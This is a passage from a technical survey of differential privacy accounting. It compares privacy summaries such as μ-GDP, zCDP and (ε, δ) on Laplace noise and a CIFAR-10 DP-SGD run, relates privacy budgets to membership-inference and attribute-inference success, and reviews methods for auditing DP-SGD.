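Gomez and colleagues compared the common summaries on two mechanisms. The first was Laplace noise of scale 1 on a quantity with sensitivity 1. The second was a training run from *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022), in which a 40-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs reached 81.4% accuracy with a published budget of (8, 10^-5).

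Two of the summaries use the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Raising its order t gives more weight to outputs with a high likelihood ratio. Rényi DP limits the divergence of order t between the output distributions on neighbouring datasets to ε(t). Zero-concentrated DP, or zCDP, limits it to ρ × t at every order above 1, so a single number ρ covers all these orders.

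| Summary | Regret for Laplace noise | Regret for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure ε | 3.43% | none exists |
| One (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10^-5 | 3.42% | 21.70% |
| ρ of zCDP | 4.83% | 21.80% |
| μ of GDP | 3.70% | 0.10% |
| Rényi DP at all orders | 3.38% | 20.80% |
| Full profile or trade-off curve | 0 | 0 |

All the summaries describe Laplace noise about equally well. For the training run, μ is over 200 times closer than the (ε, δ) pair. μ also describes the training run more closely than ε describes Laplace noise, even though people usually state the Laplace guarantee as a pure ε.

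The best attack on the training run is wrong about 21.7% of the time when the target record is equally likely to be in or out of the training data. The (epsilon, delta) pair and zCDP have regrets of about the same size, so neither summary rules out an attacker who is almost never wrong.

zCDP does this badly because of the sampling. At low orders the Rényi divergence of the run is about 1.2 × t. As t rises, the divergence depends more and more on the very rare case in which the target's image lands in every batch, and the protection from sampling disappears. A ρ that holds at every order has to be about 11.3, the value for the same training with no sampling at all.

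The same rare case affects μ. One image has about a 10^-969 chance of being in all 2,000 batches, and if it is, the run protects it no better than 2,000 plain Gaussian releases, for which μ is √2000/9.4, or 4.76. The definition of μ-GDP covers every false-positive rate down to zero, and at low enough rates this chance means that no μ below 4.76 holds. The accountant gives a lower μ because it cuts off the extreme tails. The cut-off has no practical effect, since a μ of about 1.6 still holds at a false-positive rate of 10^-100, but it makes the comparison favour μ over zCDP, which is calculated without one.

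The Rényi figure of 20.8% also overstates the problem. Gomez and colleagues found the exact conversion from Rényi DP to a trade-off curve slow and numerically unstable, so they used a simpler formula that gives looser bounds. Orders close to 1 are enough to show that an attacker at even odds is wrong at least 14.9% of the time, so an exact conversion would bring the regret down to 7% or less. That is still far from 0.10%, and the conversion always loses some information.

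### Three values of μ for the same ε

Gomez and colleagues attach three different values of μ to ε = 8, and each belongs to a different setting.

The value 1.57 describes the CIFAR-10 run itself, which used σ = 9.4, batches of about 16,384 out of 50,000 images, and 2,000 steps. The documentation on PyPI, the public index of Python software, shows the authors' program returning μ = 1.5686 and a regret of 0.00102 for these settings. At δ = 10^-5, this μ gives an ε of about 7.4. The published ε of 8 is higher because De and colleagues used a Rényi accountant, which overestimates ε.

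A Gaussian mechanism without sampling that satisfies (8, 10^-5) exactly has μ = 1.67. Gomez and colleagues list this value in their conversion table for readers who know only an (ε, δ) pair.

The value 1.3 at the head of the ε = 8 column in a reworked version of De and colleagues' results appears to be a mistake. When there are many steps, each with a small effect, μ approaches a limit that *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) gives as μ² = r(e^(1/σ²) − 1), where r is the number of passes through the data divided by the number of batches per pass. The same formula applies to independent sampling, and it can be used to recompute all four column headings from the published settings. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, of which 10,000 are reserved for testing.

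| Published ε | σ | Steps | μ in the column heading | Limit with 60,000 images | Limit with 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 906 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 24 | 1,156 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,765 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 9.4 | 2,000 | 1.3 | 1.30 | 1.56 |

All four headings match a sampling rate based on 60,000 images, but the networks trained on 50,000. A μ of 1.3 would mean an ε just under 6 at δ = 10^-5, so the headings make the runs look more private than they were.

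The columns also cover models trained on ImageNet, where δ is 8 × 10^-7. A plain Gaussian mechanism with that δ and ε = 8 has a μ of about 1.5, so one heading cannot be right for both datasets. Gomez and colleagues made this table to show that values of μ are comparable across datasets, so each row needed a μ computed from its own settings. The error does not affect the regret of 0.10%, which they computed with the correct 50,000 images.

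### Early versions understated the loss

Many researchers distrust μ because early work applied the limit formula directly to training runs, as if the number of steps were infinite. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* notes that this theory has no error bound for a finite number of steps. Gopi and colleagues plotted an example with a sampling rate of 0.1%, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10^-7, in which the formula gave an ε well below the true one.

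After 1,000 steps at these settings, the formula gives μ of about 0.06, and hence ε of about 0.27. Suppose an attacker guesses "member" if any step's output, measured along the target's gradient, is above 4.9 times the clipping threshold. This happens in about 4.5 of every 10 million runs without the target's record and in about 10 of every 10 million with it. Subtracting the δ of 1 in 10 million from the second rate leaves 9, about twice the first. The true ε is at least 0.68, two and a half times the formula's answer.

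The formula fails here because it treats the total loss as a sum of many small contributions. In this run the target enters about one batch in 1,000 steps, and the noise in that batch is weak, so nearly all of the leak comes from a single step. In the CIFAR-10 run, by contrast, each image enters about 655 batches under heavy noise, and the formula gives 1.56, close to the 1.57 from the numerical procedure.

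Gomez and colleagues reply that critics have confused the definition of μ-GDP with one way of calculating μ. The definition doesn't refer to an infinite number of steps. Their procedure starts from the accountant's curve for the actual run and picks a μ that doesn't overstate the privacy that curve shows. This answers the objection, except for the cut-off tails, but only for values of μ computed this way. A μ in an older paper may have come from the limit formula, so its source is worth checking.

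### Mechanisms that μ describes badly

Gomez and colleagues prove that every mechanism with a pure ε guarantee is also μ-GDP, with

μ = −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^ε + 1)).

At ε = 1, the Gaussian curve with μ = 1.23 passes through the corner of the randomised-response curve. The two curves also meet at both ends, and the Gaussian curve is lower everywhere else. The regret for randomised response is 5.8%, well above the 1% threshold.

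The mismatch is largest for attackers who make few false accusations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no attacker can identify more than 2.7% of members from a randomised-response report at ε = 1, but the bound from μ = 1.23 allows 13.7%. At a false-positive rate of 10^-5, the μ bound is about 45 times too high. A data holder who replaced ε with μ would lose the most useful property of a pure guarantee, its fixed limit on how strong the evidence from a report can be.

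Some mechanisms have no finite μ. Under any finite μ, an attacker who has no false positives catches no members, because f_μ(0) = 1. Against the leaky version of randomised response, however, such an attacker can catch a share δ of members. The favourite-colour table has no finite μ for the same reason. Gomez and colleagues use leaky randomised response to show that for every ε and every δ above 0, some mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-DP but not μ-GDP for any μ. Someone who knows only one such pair must therefore also know what kind of noise the mechanism added before converting it to μ.

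Nobody has worked out the curve in general for some other mechanisms. One is Report-Noisy-Max, which adds noise to several scores and publishes only the name of the highest. It is part of PATE, a training method in which many models vote on each label.

### What a regret below 1% can hide

Regret is an absolute difference in error, so it is insensitive to some attackers. If the attacker thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the target is a member, always guessing "non-member" is wrong only 0.1% of the time. The actual and implied minimum errors both lie between 0 and 0.1%, so they differ by at most 0.1%. Any summary therefore passes the 1% test for this attacker, even one that rules out no attacks.

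Researchers who run membership attacks pay most attention to very low false-positive rates, which matter most when members are rare. A small regret does not guarantee a close fit at these rates. Randomised response at ε = 0.1 passes the test, with a regret of about 0.75% when summarised by μ. At a false-positive rate of 10^-5, the best attack on it catches 1.1 of every 100,000 members, while the corresponding μ of 0.125 allows 1.7, over 50% more. This error is on the safe side because it overstates the attack's success. Gomez and colleagues plotted the curves for their training runs on logarithmic scales and found a close fit at low false-positive rates.

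Kaissis and colleagues still argue for using regret. Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a low false-positive rate, so they could choose the rate that makes their own result look best, whereas regret takes every prior belief into account. For data holders who expect a particular kind of attacker, Kaissis and colleagues suggest weighting the minimum errors by how likely each prior belief is. In one of their comparisons of two training runs, the unweighted regret slightly favoured the second run, but the first was better throughout when they gave more weight to attackers who were already nearly sure one way or the other.

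### Is it really one number?

Gomez and colleagues also answer a second objection, that μ with its regret is just another pair of numbers, like ε with δ. They reply that a value of ε means little without its δ, while μ is a valid bound whatever the regret, which measures only how loose the bound is. Two values of μ are therefore always comparable, even if they come from different datasets.

Two values of μ are comparable as guarantees, but the mechanisms behind them may rank differently. Laplace noise of scale 1 on a count has μ = 1.03, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 has μ = 1, so by μ the Gaussian release is slightly more private. Yet when Kaissis and colleagues compared the same pair, the Gaussian release was riskier in the worst case. The Laplace mechanism's regret of 3.70% indicates that its μ is loose. Ranking mechanisms, rather than just knowing that each is safe to some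 level, requires both μ and the regret.

For DP-SGD the second number is often unnecessary. Gomez and colleagues calculated the regret for many combinations of noise, sampling rate and number of steps. The fit always improved with more steps and with more noise. The sampling rate had an irregular effect, and the rate with the worst fit varied with the noise level. From these results they derived the rule of thumb that the regret is below 1% when σ is at least 2 and there are at least 400 steps. All four runs in the CIFAR-10 table meet both conditions. Gopi and colleagues' example, with σ = 0.8, and a run that Kaissis and colleagues used as a baseline, with σ = 0.54, do not. Anyone training with so little noise has to compute the regret.

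Outside machine learning, Gomez and colleagues found that μ also closely fits the algorithm behind the 2020 US census tables. Many other methods, including some for generating synthetic data, combine plain Gaussian releases, and for these μ is exact and can be computed without an accountant.

Even an exact μ covers only the releases included in the calculation. De and colleagues chose their settings by running many trials on the same images, and they state that their budget excludes the privacy cost of this tuning. The μ of 1.57 also excludes it.

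## What the same budget says about attack success

Someone who reads that a model has ε = 8 or μ = 1.57 will want to know how often an attacker could correctly tell that a particular record was in the data. The trade-off curve gives a different rate for each kind of attacker, so the figure people quote depends on which kind they assume.

### Four measures of success

An attack's advantage is the largest gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates. It is a suitable measure when the attacker cares equally about both kinds of error. If half of the candidates are members, such an attacker guesses correctly (1 + advantage)/2 of the time.

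An attacker who plans to act on the guess may care much more about wrongly accusing someone than about missing a member. The usual measure for this attacker is the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, often 1% or 0.1%. Advantage can greatly understate the threat from such an attacker. An attack that flags 1% of members and no nonmembers is always right about the people it flags, but its advantage is only 0.01.

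Dividing the true-positive rate by the false-positive rate gives a ratio that Kulynych and Honkela call the multiplicative advantage. They prefer it to the difference between the two rates because it stays informative when both are tiny. Under a pure ε guarantee, the ratio never exceeds e^ε.

Precision is the share of "member" guesses that are right. Unlike the other measures, it depends on how many of the candidates are members:

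odds that a "member" guess is right = (true-positive rate / false-positive rate) × (members / non-members).

The budget limits the first factor. The second depends on the pool of people the attacker is testing, and adding noise doesn't change it. Kulynych and Honkela assume in their precision tables that half the candidates are members, which makes mechanisms easier to compare but is unusual in practice.

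### When members are rare

*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on patients a hospital admitted during an epidemic. The candidates are everybody in the city, so most are not patients. In the paper's worked case, the budget is (5, 10^-5), the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, and there are 100 non-members for every member. The budget alone then allows a true-positive rate of up to 99.3% and an advantage of up to 0.98.

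Suppose the attacker tests 10,100 people, of whom 100 are patients. The attack flags 99 of the patients and 1% of the other 10,000, which is another 100 people, so about half of the names on the list are wrong. With the same two rates, precision depends on the share of members as follows.

| Share of candidates who are members | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 91.7% |
| 1% | 50.1% |
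| 0.1% | 9.0% |

Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that advantage "grossly overestimates the privacy threat" in such cases. That is true if the threat is that an attacker gets a reliable list of patients. But the chance that each person on the list is a patient has risen from 1% to 50%, and an employer or insurer might well act on that.

If the attacker is more selective and keeps the false-positive rate to 0.1%, the same pair allows a true-positive rate of 14.8% and a precision of about 60%. A pure guarantee at ε = 5 would cap precision at about 60% for every attack, however selective. With δ = 10^-5, the cap rises as the false-positive rate falls. At a false-positive rate of 10^-8, the pair allows an attack that identifies about one member in 87,000 with a precision of 92%.

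A Gaussian release at (5, 10^-5) is much safer than the discussion above suggests. Its μ is about 1.12, so at a false-positive rate of 1% the best attack identifies 11% of members. The list would then contain 11 patients and 100 other people.

In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) set a far higher bar for a genuine threat. They assume that 10% of the candidates are members and require a precision of at least 95%, because at lower precision a person flagged as a member can plausibly deny being in the data. By the odds formula, such an attack needs a true-positive rate at least 171 times its false-positive rate. A pure guarantee rules out such an attack whenever ε is below ln 171, or about 5.14.

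They also argue that membership can reveal somebody's other attributes with certainty only if the training data cover a whole population, in which case everybody already knows who the members are. The argument holds for certainty, but differential privacy aims more broadly to limit any change in the attacker's beliefs, and a belief can do harm even when it is far from certain.

### Three releases of one count

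Two mechanisms with ε = 1 can carry quite different risks, and so can two mechanisms with the same advantage. The table compares three ways of adding noise to Ana's count: Laplace noise at ε = 1, Gaussian noise that satisfies (1, 10^-5) exactly, and Gaussian noise with its spread set so that the best attack has the same advantage as it does against the Laplace noise.

| Noise on the count | Standard deviation | Advantage | True-positive rate at 10% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
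|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, ε = 1 | 1.41 | 0.39 | 27% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| Gaussian, (1, 10^-5), μ = 0.27 | 3.73 | 0.11 | 16% | 2.0% | 0.24% |
| Gaussian, μ = 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 40% | 9.7% | 2.0% |

For Laplace noise, each true-positive rate in the table is e times the false-positive rate. The Gaussian rows come from the formula for f_μ. For example, at a 1% false-positive rate, the attacker's threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the non-member mean, so with μ = 1.03 a member's output exceeds it with probability Φ(1.03 − 2.33), or 9.7%.

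The first two rows have the same ε, but the Laplace release gives the attacker almost four times the advantage. Gaussian noise must be 2.6 times as spread out as Laplace noise to keep its rare, revealing outputs within δ = 10^-5, and the extra noise also protects people against ordinary attackers. The Gaussian release allows a slightly higher true-positive rate than the Laplace one only at false-positive rates below about 0.015%.

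The Laplace release and the less noisy Gaussian release give an attacker the same advantage, so an attacker who starts at even odds does equally well against both. If the attacker wants few false accusations, the Gaussian release is more vulnerable. The attacker's true-positive rate against it is 3.6 times as high as against the Laplace release at a false-positive rate of 1%, and over seven times as high at 0.1%.

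| Noise on the count | Precision if 50% are members | If 10% are | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, ε = 1 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| Gaussian, (1, 10^-5), μ = 0.27 | 70% | 21% | 2.4% |
| Gaussian, μ = 1.03 | 95% | 69% | 17% |

Only Laplace noise limits how certain the attacker can be. At even prior odds the limit is 73%, however selective the attacker is. Under Gaussian noise with μ = 1.03, an attacker can identify 2% of members, and about 95% of the people it flags as members will be members.

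How much the missing ceiling matters depends on μ. The Gaussian release at μ = 0.27 has no ceiling either, but an attacker could reach 95% precision only on an output that appears less than once in 10^26 releases. Even at μ = 1.03, an attack can meet Jebreel and colleagues' standard, 95% precision when 10% of candidates are members, for only about nine members in a million.

Ghazi and Issa propose stating the advantage next to ε, which would distinguish the first two rows at a glance and tighten the Laplace guarantee. At a false-positive rate of 26.9%, ε = 1 alone limits the true-positive rate to 73.1%. Adding the 0.393 bound on the advantage lowers that limit to 66.2%, and the best attack reaches 65.8%.

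### What ε = 8 can mean

The differences grow with the budget. The table compares the CIFAR-10 training run, whose published budget is (8, 10^-5), with other mechanisms that could be described as having ε = 8. The last column gives the largest share of members that an attacker can identify with 95% precision when 10% of the candidates are members.

| Mechanism | Advantage | True-positive rate at 10% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% | Members named with 95% precision |
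|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything allowed by (8, 10^-5) | 0.999 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Laplace noise, ε = 8 | 0.98 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 92% | 98.5% |
| Plain Gaussian noise at (8, 10^-5), μ = 1.67 | 0.60 | 65% | 26% | 7.8% | 2.6% |
| The CIFAR-10 run, μ = 1.57 | 0.57 | 61% | 22% | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Laplace noise at ε = 8 protects hardly anyone. Its scale on a count is 1/8, so the published number usually rounds to the true one. It caps the likelihood ratio at e^8, or 2,981, which is too high to help in practice. The CIFAR-10 run allows a higher ratio only at false-positive rates below about six in a billion. So although pure guarantees are usually ranked as stronger, that ranking doesn't show which of two mechanisms at ε = 8 leaks more.

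The Gaussian guarantee still allows an attacker to name 1.4% of members with 95% precision. If all 50,000 records were as exposed as the worst case, the attacker's list would have hundreds of correct entries. These figures limit an attacker with full access to every noisy training step, and an outsider who sees only the finished model would probably do much worse.

Many published conversions still use the first row's method. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers*, from October 2026, converts ε directly into the highest rate of correct guesses when both answers are equally likely, with the formula (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1). This gives 73.1% at ε = 1, 99.33% at ε = 5 and 99.995% at ε = 10. For plain Gaussian noise at the same values of ε and δ = 10^-5, the best attack is right about 55%, 71% and 84% of the time.

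Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms*, had already pointed out the problem. They computed the advantage directly from the sequence of noisy training steps instead of from ε, treating the attack as a test between two Gaussian mixtures. For one DP-SGD setting with ε = 4, this gave an upper bound of 0.36 on the advantage, compared with 0.97 from converting ε. They warn that their figures use the add-or-remove definition of neighbours, and that the advantage can be up to twice as large if the attacker is instead trying to tell which of two records was in the data.

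### Turning a familiar ε into μ

Recommended budgets are usually given as values of ε, so a data holder who wants to budget in μ needs a way to convert them. Gomez and colleagues' formula from the previous section is unsuitable because the μ it gives, 1.23 at ε = 1, allows selective attackers far more success than the pure guarantee does.

Kulynych and Honkela ask the opposite question: how small must μ be for a Gaussian mechanism to be as safe as a pure guarantee at ε? Because the two curves have different shapes, the answer depends on which attacker they match. They try three methods. One finds the μ at which the ratio of true to false positives reaches e^ε at a chosen false-positive rate, which gives

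μ = Φ⁻¹(e^ε·α) − Φ⁻¹(α)

for small α. Another matches the precision of the two guarantees at a chosen true-positive rate. The table gives their results for ε = 1.

| What the Gaussian guarantee has to match | At a rate of 10^-2 | 10^-3 | 10^-4 | 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of true to false positives, at this false-positive rate | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Precision, at this true-positive rate | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

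The third method, which is standard, is to require a particular (ε, δ). It gives μ = 0.27 for δ = 10^-5 and 0.24 for δ = 10^-6.

From such tables, which cover ε up to 2, they recommend μ ≈ ε/5 as a cautious general rule and μ ≈ ε/3 where low-probability events can be ignored. At ε = 1, setting μ = ε/3 keeps the ratio under e only for false-positive rates above roughly 0.2%, while μ = ε/5 does so down to about one in two million. Both rules fail at low enough false-positive rates, because a Gaussian ratio eventually exceeds any bound. Guaranteeing δ = 10^-9 at ε = 1 requires μ = 0.18, slightly below ε/5.

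Because the rule matches the tail this closely, it is very strict about everything else. At ε = 1 it gives μ = 0.2, for which the best attack has an advantage of 0.08, compared with 0.39 for Laplace noise. At large budgets it is even stricter relative to the pure guarantee it replaces. For ε = 8, matching the ratio at a false-positive rate of 10^-5 would allow μ = 2.4, while ε/5 gives 1.6, about the level of the CIFAR-10 run. The rule therefore changes little for someone who already accepts (8, 10^-5) for Gaussian training, but using it in place of a pure guarantee at ε = 1 requires adding a good deal of noise.

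### Choosing the noise from the attack

A data holder can also choose the noise directly from the attack they want to prevent, without setting ε. Suppose they are releasing one count with Gaussian noise and want no attacker with a false-positive rate of 10% to catch more than 30% of members. The usual method uses a single (ε, δ) pair, which limits the true-positive rate to e^ε × 10% + δ. To meet the target, ε must be about ln 3, or 1.10, which at δ = 10^-5 requires noise with a standard deviation of 3.4. With that much noise, the best attack at the same false-positive rate catches only 16% of members. On the Gaussian curve, μ = 0.76 meets the 30% target exactly, and a standard deviation of 1.3 is enough.

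In their 2024 paper on attack-aware noise calibration, Kulynych and colleagues extended this to DP-SGD, where no simple formula gives the curve. The data holder picks a false-positive rate and the highest acceptable true-positive rate. A program then finds the noise level by binary search, computing the trade-off curve for each trial level and checking it against the target. Computing one point takes about half a second, and the whole search takes about a minute for a run of 10,000 steps.

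They simulated target true-positive rates between 10% and 50%, at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The direct method needed as little as half the noise of the route through (ε, δ). They then adapted the language model GPT-2 to classify sentences by sentiment, and the direct method was up to 18.3 percentage points more accurate at the same stated level of risk.

The gain comes entirely from more exact accounting. A model trained by the direct method has less noise and leaks more than one trained by the older route, which protected people more than the data holder had promised. The direct method makes it clear that there is a choice about whether to trade that extra protection for accuracy.

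Calibrating to advantage saves even more noise, up to 3.5 times in a simulation by Kulynych and colleagues, but they warn against it. For a target advantage of 0.5, which is 75% accuracy when members and non-members are equally likely, the older route again leads to ε = ln 3. That limits an attacker with a 10% false-positive rate to catching 30% of members. The advantage target alone would allow 60%, and Kulynych and colleagues prove that some mechanism comes close to that limit. Gaussian noise with an advantage of 0.5 has μ = 1.35 and is only a little better, allowing 53%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it allows 16%, compared with 3% for ε = ln 3.

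The warning also applies to newer methods. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* gives a formula for random allocation, which uses each record once per epoch, or pass through the data. With M steps per epoch, E epochs and noise multiplier σ, the accuracy of any attack at even odds is at most

1/2 + 1/4 × √((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1).

Solving this for σ takes about a microsecond. An exact calculation takes seconds and shows that 13% to 20% less noise is enough in the paper's main experiments. No accountant that uses only M, E and σ can certify the same budget with less noise than the exact calculation gives.

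For a single epoch of 1,000 steps and a target accuracy of 60%, the formula gives σ = 0.44, which is very little noise. The record is usually hidden because the attacker does not know which of the 1,000 steps contains it, but in an unlucky run it stands out anyway. An attacker who sees every step and guesses "member" only when one output is extreme can catch about 0.04% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, a ratio of 40. For a plain Gaussian release with the same 60% accuracy, the ratio would be about 9. The formula meets its accuracy target, but that target gives little protection to the few people whom the noise happens to expose.

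Setting the target at a low false-positive rate avoids this, provided the rate is low enough. Limiting an attack to finding 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% guarantees only that it finds no more than 10% at lower rates. In the Gaussian case, the ratio of true to false positives rises from 10 at a false-positive rate of 1% to about 20 at 0.1%. Kulynych and colleagues leave open which targets to choose and whether a conventional 5% is compatible with data protection law.

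### Guessing attributes and rebuilding records

Attackers often want to learn something other than whether a person is in a dataset, such as a hospital patient's diagnosis or whole record. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) shows that one trade-off curve limits all of these attacks.

They consider an attacker who knows every record except the target's and has some idea of what the target's might be. The attacker wins by guessing an attribute, by rebuilding the record closely enough, or by writing a description that fits the target and nobody else in the data, which European data protection guidance calls singling out. Let the baseline be the best chance of winning without seeing the output. Then

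chance of success ≤ 1 − f(baseline),

where f is the mechanism's trade-off curve.

The proof treats each guess as a membership attack. If the target's record were missing from the data, the output would carry no information about it, so the attacker's success rate, averaged over the possible records, would be no higher than the baseline. Including a given record can raise the probability of the outputs that lead the attacker to guess it only as far as f allows, and because f is convex, the same limit holds for the average.

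The true-positive rates in the tables above are therefore also upper limits on an attacker's chance of guessing correctly when the baseline equals the false-positive rate. Suppose the attacker wants to know which of ten equally likely age brackets Ana belongs to, so the baseline is 10%. The chance of success is at most 27% from the Laplace count at ε = 1, 16% from the Gaussian count at (1, 10^-5), and 40% from the Gaussian count at μ = 1.03. The increase over the baseline never exceeds the advantage, whatever the baseline is.

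The bound can be loose. For a yes-or-no attribute at even odds, it allows 82% success against the Laplace count. But if the noise already covers replacing one record with another, the attacker only has to tell two neighbouring datasets apart, and the best guess is right 70% of the time. Kulynych and colleagues derive a tighter bound for binary attributes.

Even so, the general bound improves on the older ones. For the state-level tables of the 2020 US census, published with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10^-10, a standard conversion from the budget allows an attack to gain more than 99 percentage points over its baseline. A calculation with Rényi divergence lowers this limit to 73 points, and the trade-off curve lowers it to 52. Another experiment with GPT-2 capped the gain in the chance of reconstructing a record at 15 points. Meeting that cap took about 20% less noise with the trade-off curve than with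 the Rényi calculation, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

A worst-case gain of 52 points is large, but it applies to an attacker whose baseline success rate is in the middle of the range. If the state-level curve is close to Gaussian, as Gomez and colleagues found for the census algorithm as a whole, its μ is about 1.4. An attacker trying to identify an attribute that one person in 10,000 has would then succeed at most about 1% of the time. That is a gain of only one percentage point, but a hundredfold increase over the baseline.

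Data holders can exploit that ambiguity. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could pick an unrealistically low baseline and report a reassuringly small gain, and they want the choice of baseline justified in public. In one of their examples, a dataset contains patients' HIV status. An attacker with no particular target might start from how common HIV is in the population, while one who has researched a particular patient would start from the patient's age, sex and neighbourhood, and could have a much higher baseline. The bound also depends on the unit of protection. If a language model's guarantee covers single documents, the bound limits what an attacker can recover about one document, and someone whose details appear in twenty documents has less protection than that.

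## How real attacks compare with the bounds

The limits on attack success in the previous section hold even against a strong adversary, and researchers test them with two kinds of experiment. An audit gives the attacker every advantage that the definition of differential privacy allows, to check whether the bound is tight and whether the software satisfies it. A practical attack gives the attacker only what an outsider might plausibly have. Low leakage in an audit may mean that the bound is loose, but in a practical attack it may only mean that the attacker knew too little.

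### Turning guesses into a lower limit

To audit a mechanism, a researcher runs it many times, adds a planted record called a canary in half of the runs, and guesses from each output whether the canary was there. Under an (ε, δ) guarantee, the true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. Rearranging this gives

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ)/false-positive rate).

Swapping members and non-members gives another lower limit, and the auditor reports the larger of the two. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) gives a cautious version of the formula that uses the lowest true-positive rate and the highest false-positive rate statistically consistent with the results, because otherwise a run of lucky guesses would look like a leak.

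Ana's count with Laplace noise at ε = 1 shows how much this caution lowers the estimate. The auditor publishes the count 1,000 times with her record and 1,000 times without it, and guesses "member" whenever the published count is above 41. Typically this flags 500 of the counts with her record and 184 of those without it. Their ratio is about e, which correctly puts ε at about 1, but at 95% confidence the auditor can only certify that ε is at least 0.80. With 100,000 counts of each kind, the certified lower bound rises to 0.98.

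*UniAud* (2025) points out that the number of runs also limits the ε an audit can certify. An attacker who made no mistakes in 1,000 runs of each kind would certify an ε of only 5.6. Certifying ε = 8 would take about 11,000 runs of each kind without a mistake, which is infeasible for a large model.

Auditors often get round this by working with μ. The error rates of any attack imply that

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(true-positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate).

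A mechanism with μ = 1.57, the value for the CIFAR-10 run, has a true ε of 7.4 at δ = 10^-5. With 1,000 runs of each kind, the direct formula certifies only ε ≥ 1.1 at that δ. The same results certify μ ≥ 1.39, which corresponds to an ε of 6.4 for a Gaussian mechanism.

Converting μ back to ε is valid only if the mechanism's whole trade-off curve is Gaussian. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) warn that assuming this can inflate an audit's result, as can testing many hypotheses on the same runs. They give counterexamples in which these shortcuts fail, and note that the audits advertised as nearly tight used both. When the attacker has full access to every step of DP-SGD, the Gaussian assumption is fairly safe because μ fits such runs well. It has less support when the attacker sees only the finished model.

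### How close audits have come

People have good reason to hope that privacy accountants overstate the risk. Modi and colleagues note that the best CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε of about 1 was only 60%, compared with over 99% without privacy. If the true ε were much smaller than the published one, engineers could add less noise.

Audits have mostly not supported the hope that DP-SGD leaks much less than its bounds allow. In 2021, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested DP-SGD with a series of increasingly powerful attackers, and the stronger attackers found more leakage, as *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The most powerful attackers in such audits can choose the canary's gradient directly instead of planting an ordinary example. According to Modi and colleagues, the 2021 audit and a 2023 follow-up were the first to get nearly tight results this way, and audits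 of this kind have certified a lower bound on ε within about 30% of the accountant's value.

These results depend on extreme conditions. Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023) point out in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* that one of Nasr's audits used an empty dataset, so the model trained either on the canary alone or on nothing. The definition of differential privacy allows this pair of datasets, but companies don't train models on either one.

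Later audits gave the attacker fewer advantages. Modi and colleagues cite two, published in 2024 and 2025, that came nearly as close to the bound with access only to the final model. The 2024 audit planted an ordinary image as the canary. So the accountant's ε is not just a result of assuming the attacker can watch training, and better accounting alone is unlikely to reduce it much. However, auditors have rarely tested anything besides DP-SGD.

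### Auditing with a single training run

In 2023, Thomas Steinke and colleagues proposed an audit that needs only one training run. The auditor prepares many canaries, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and then guesses which canaries were included.

The same idea works on a single published table of 1,000 counts with Laplace noise at ε = 1. For each cell, the auditor tosses a coin and adds a planted record on heads, then guesses from the published count whether a record was added. Under the guarantee, each guess has at most a 73.1% chance of being right. An auditor who guesses for every cell gets about 697 right and can certify ε ≥ 0.72. Skipping the cells where the evidence is weak leaves about 684 guesses, of which 500 are right, and raises the certified bound to ε ≥ 0.85.

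All the canaries affect the same model parameters, so guesses about them are not independent and ordinary confidence limits don't apply. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes an auditing toolkit, explains that one-run methods instead bound the probability of a given number of correct guesses. When δ is above zero, this bound has an error that grows with δ times the number of canaries.

Early one-run audits also threw away information by reducing each canary to a yes-or-no guess. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) keep the canaries' scores and show that for DP-SGD, with access to the training steps, the normalised sum of these scores is approximately normal, which lets them derive tighter limits. In the table of counts, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in each cell, the true ε at δ = 10^-5 is 4.4. Guessing yes or no for every cell certifies only 0.69, while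 fitting a Gaussian curve to the scores certifies about 3.9. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) also reports tight results for Gaussian noise with random sampling.

Other recent audits test the whole trade-off curve instead of one (ε, δ) pair. *PrivacyGuard* includes a 2025 method that audits the curve and then converts the result into ε. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that checks for violations anywhere on the curve and stops sampling once it has enough data to decide, so the auditor does not have to fix the number of runs in advance.

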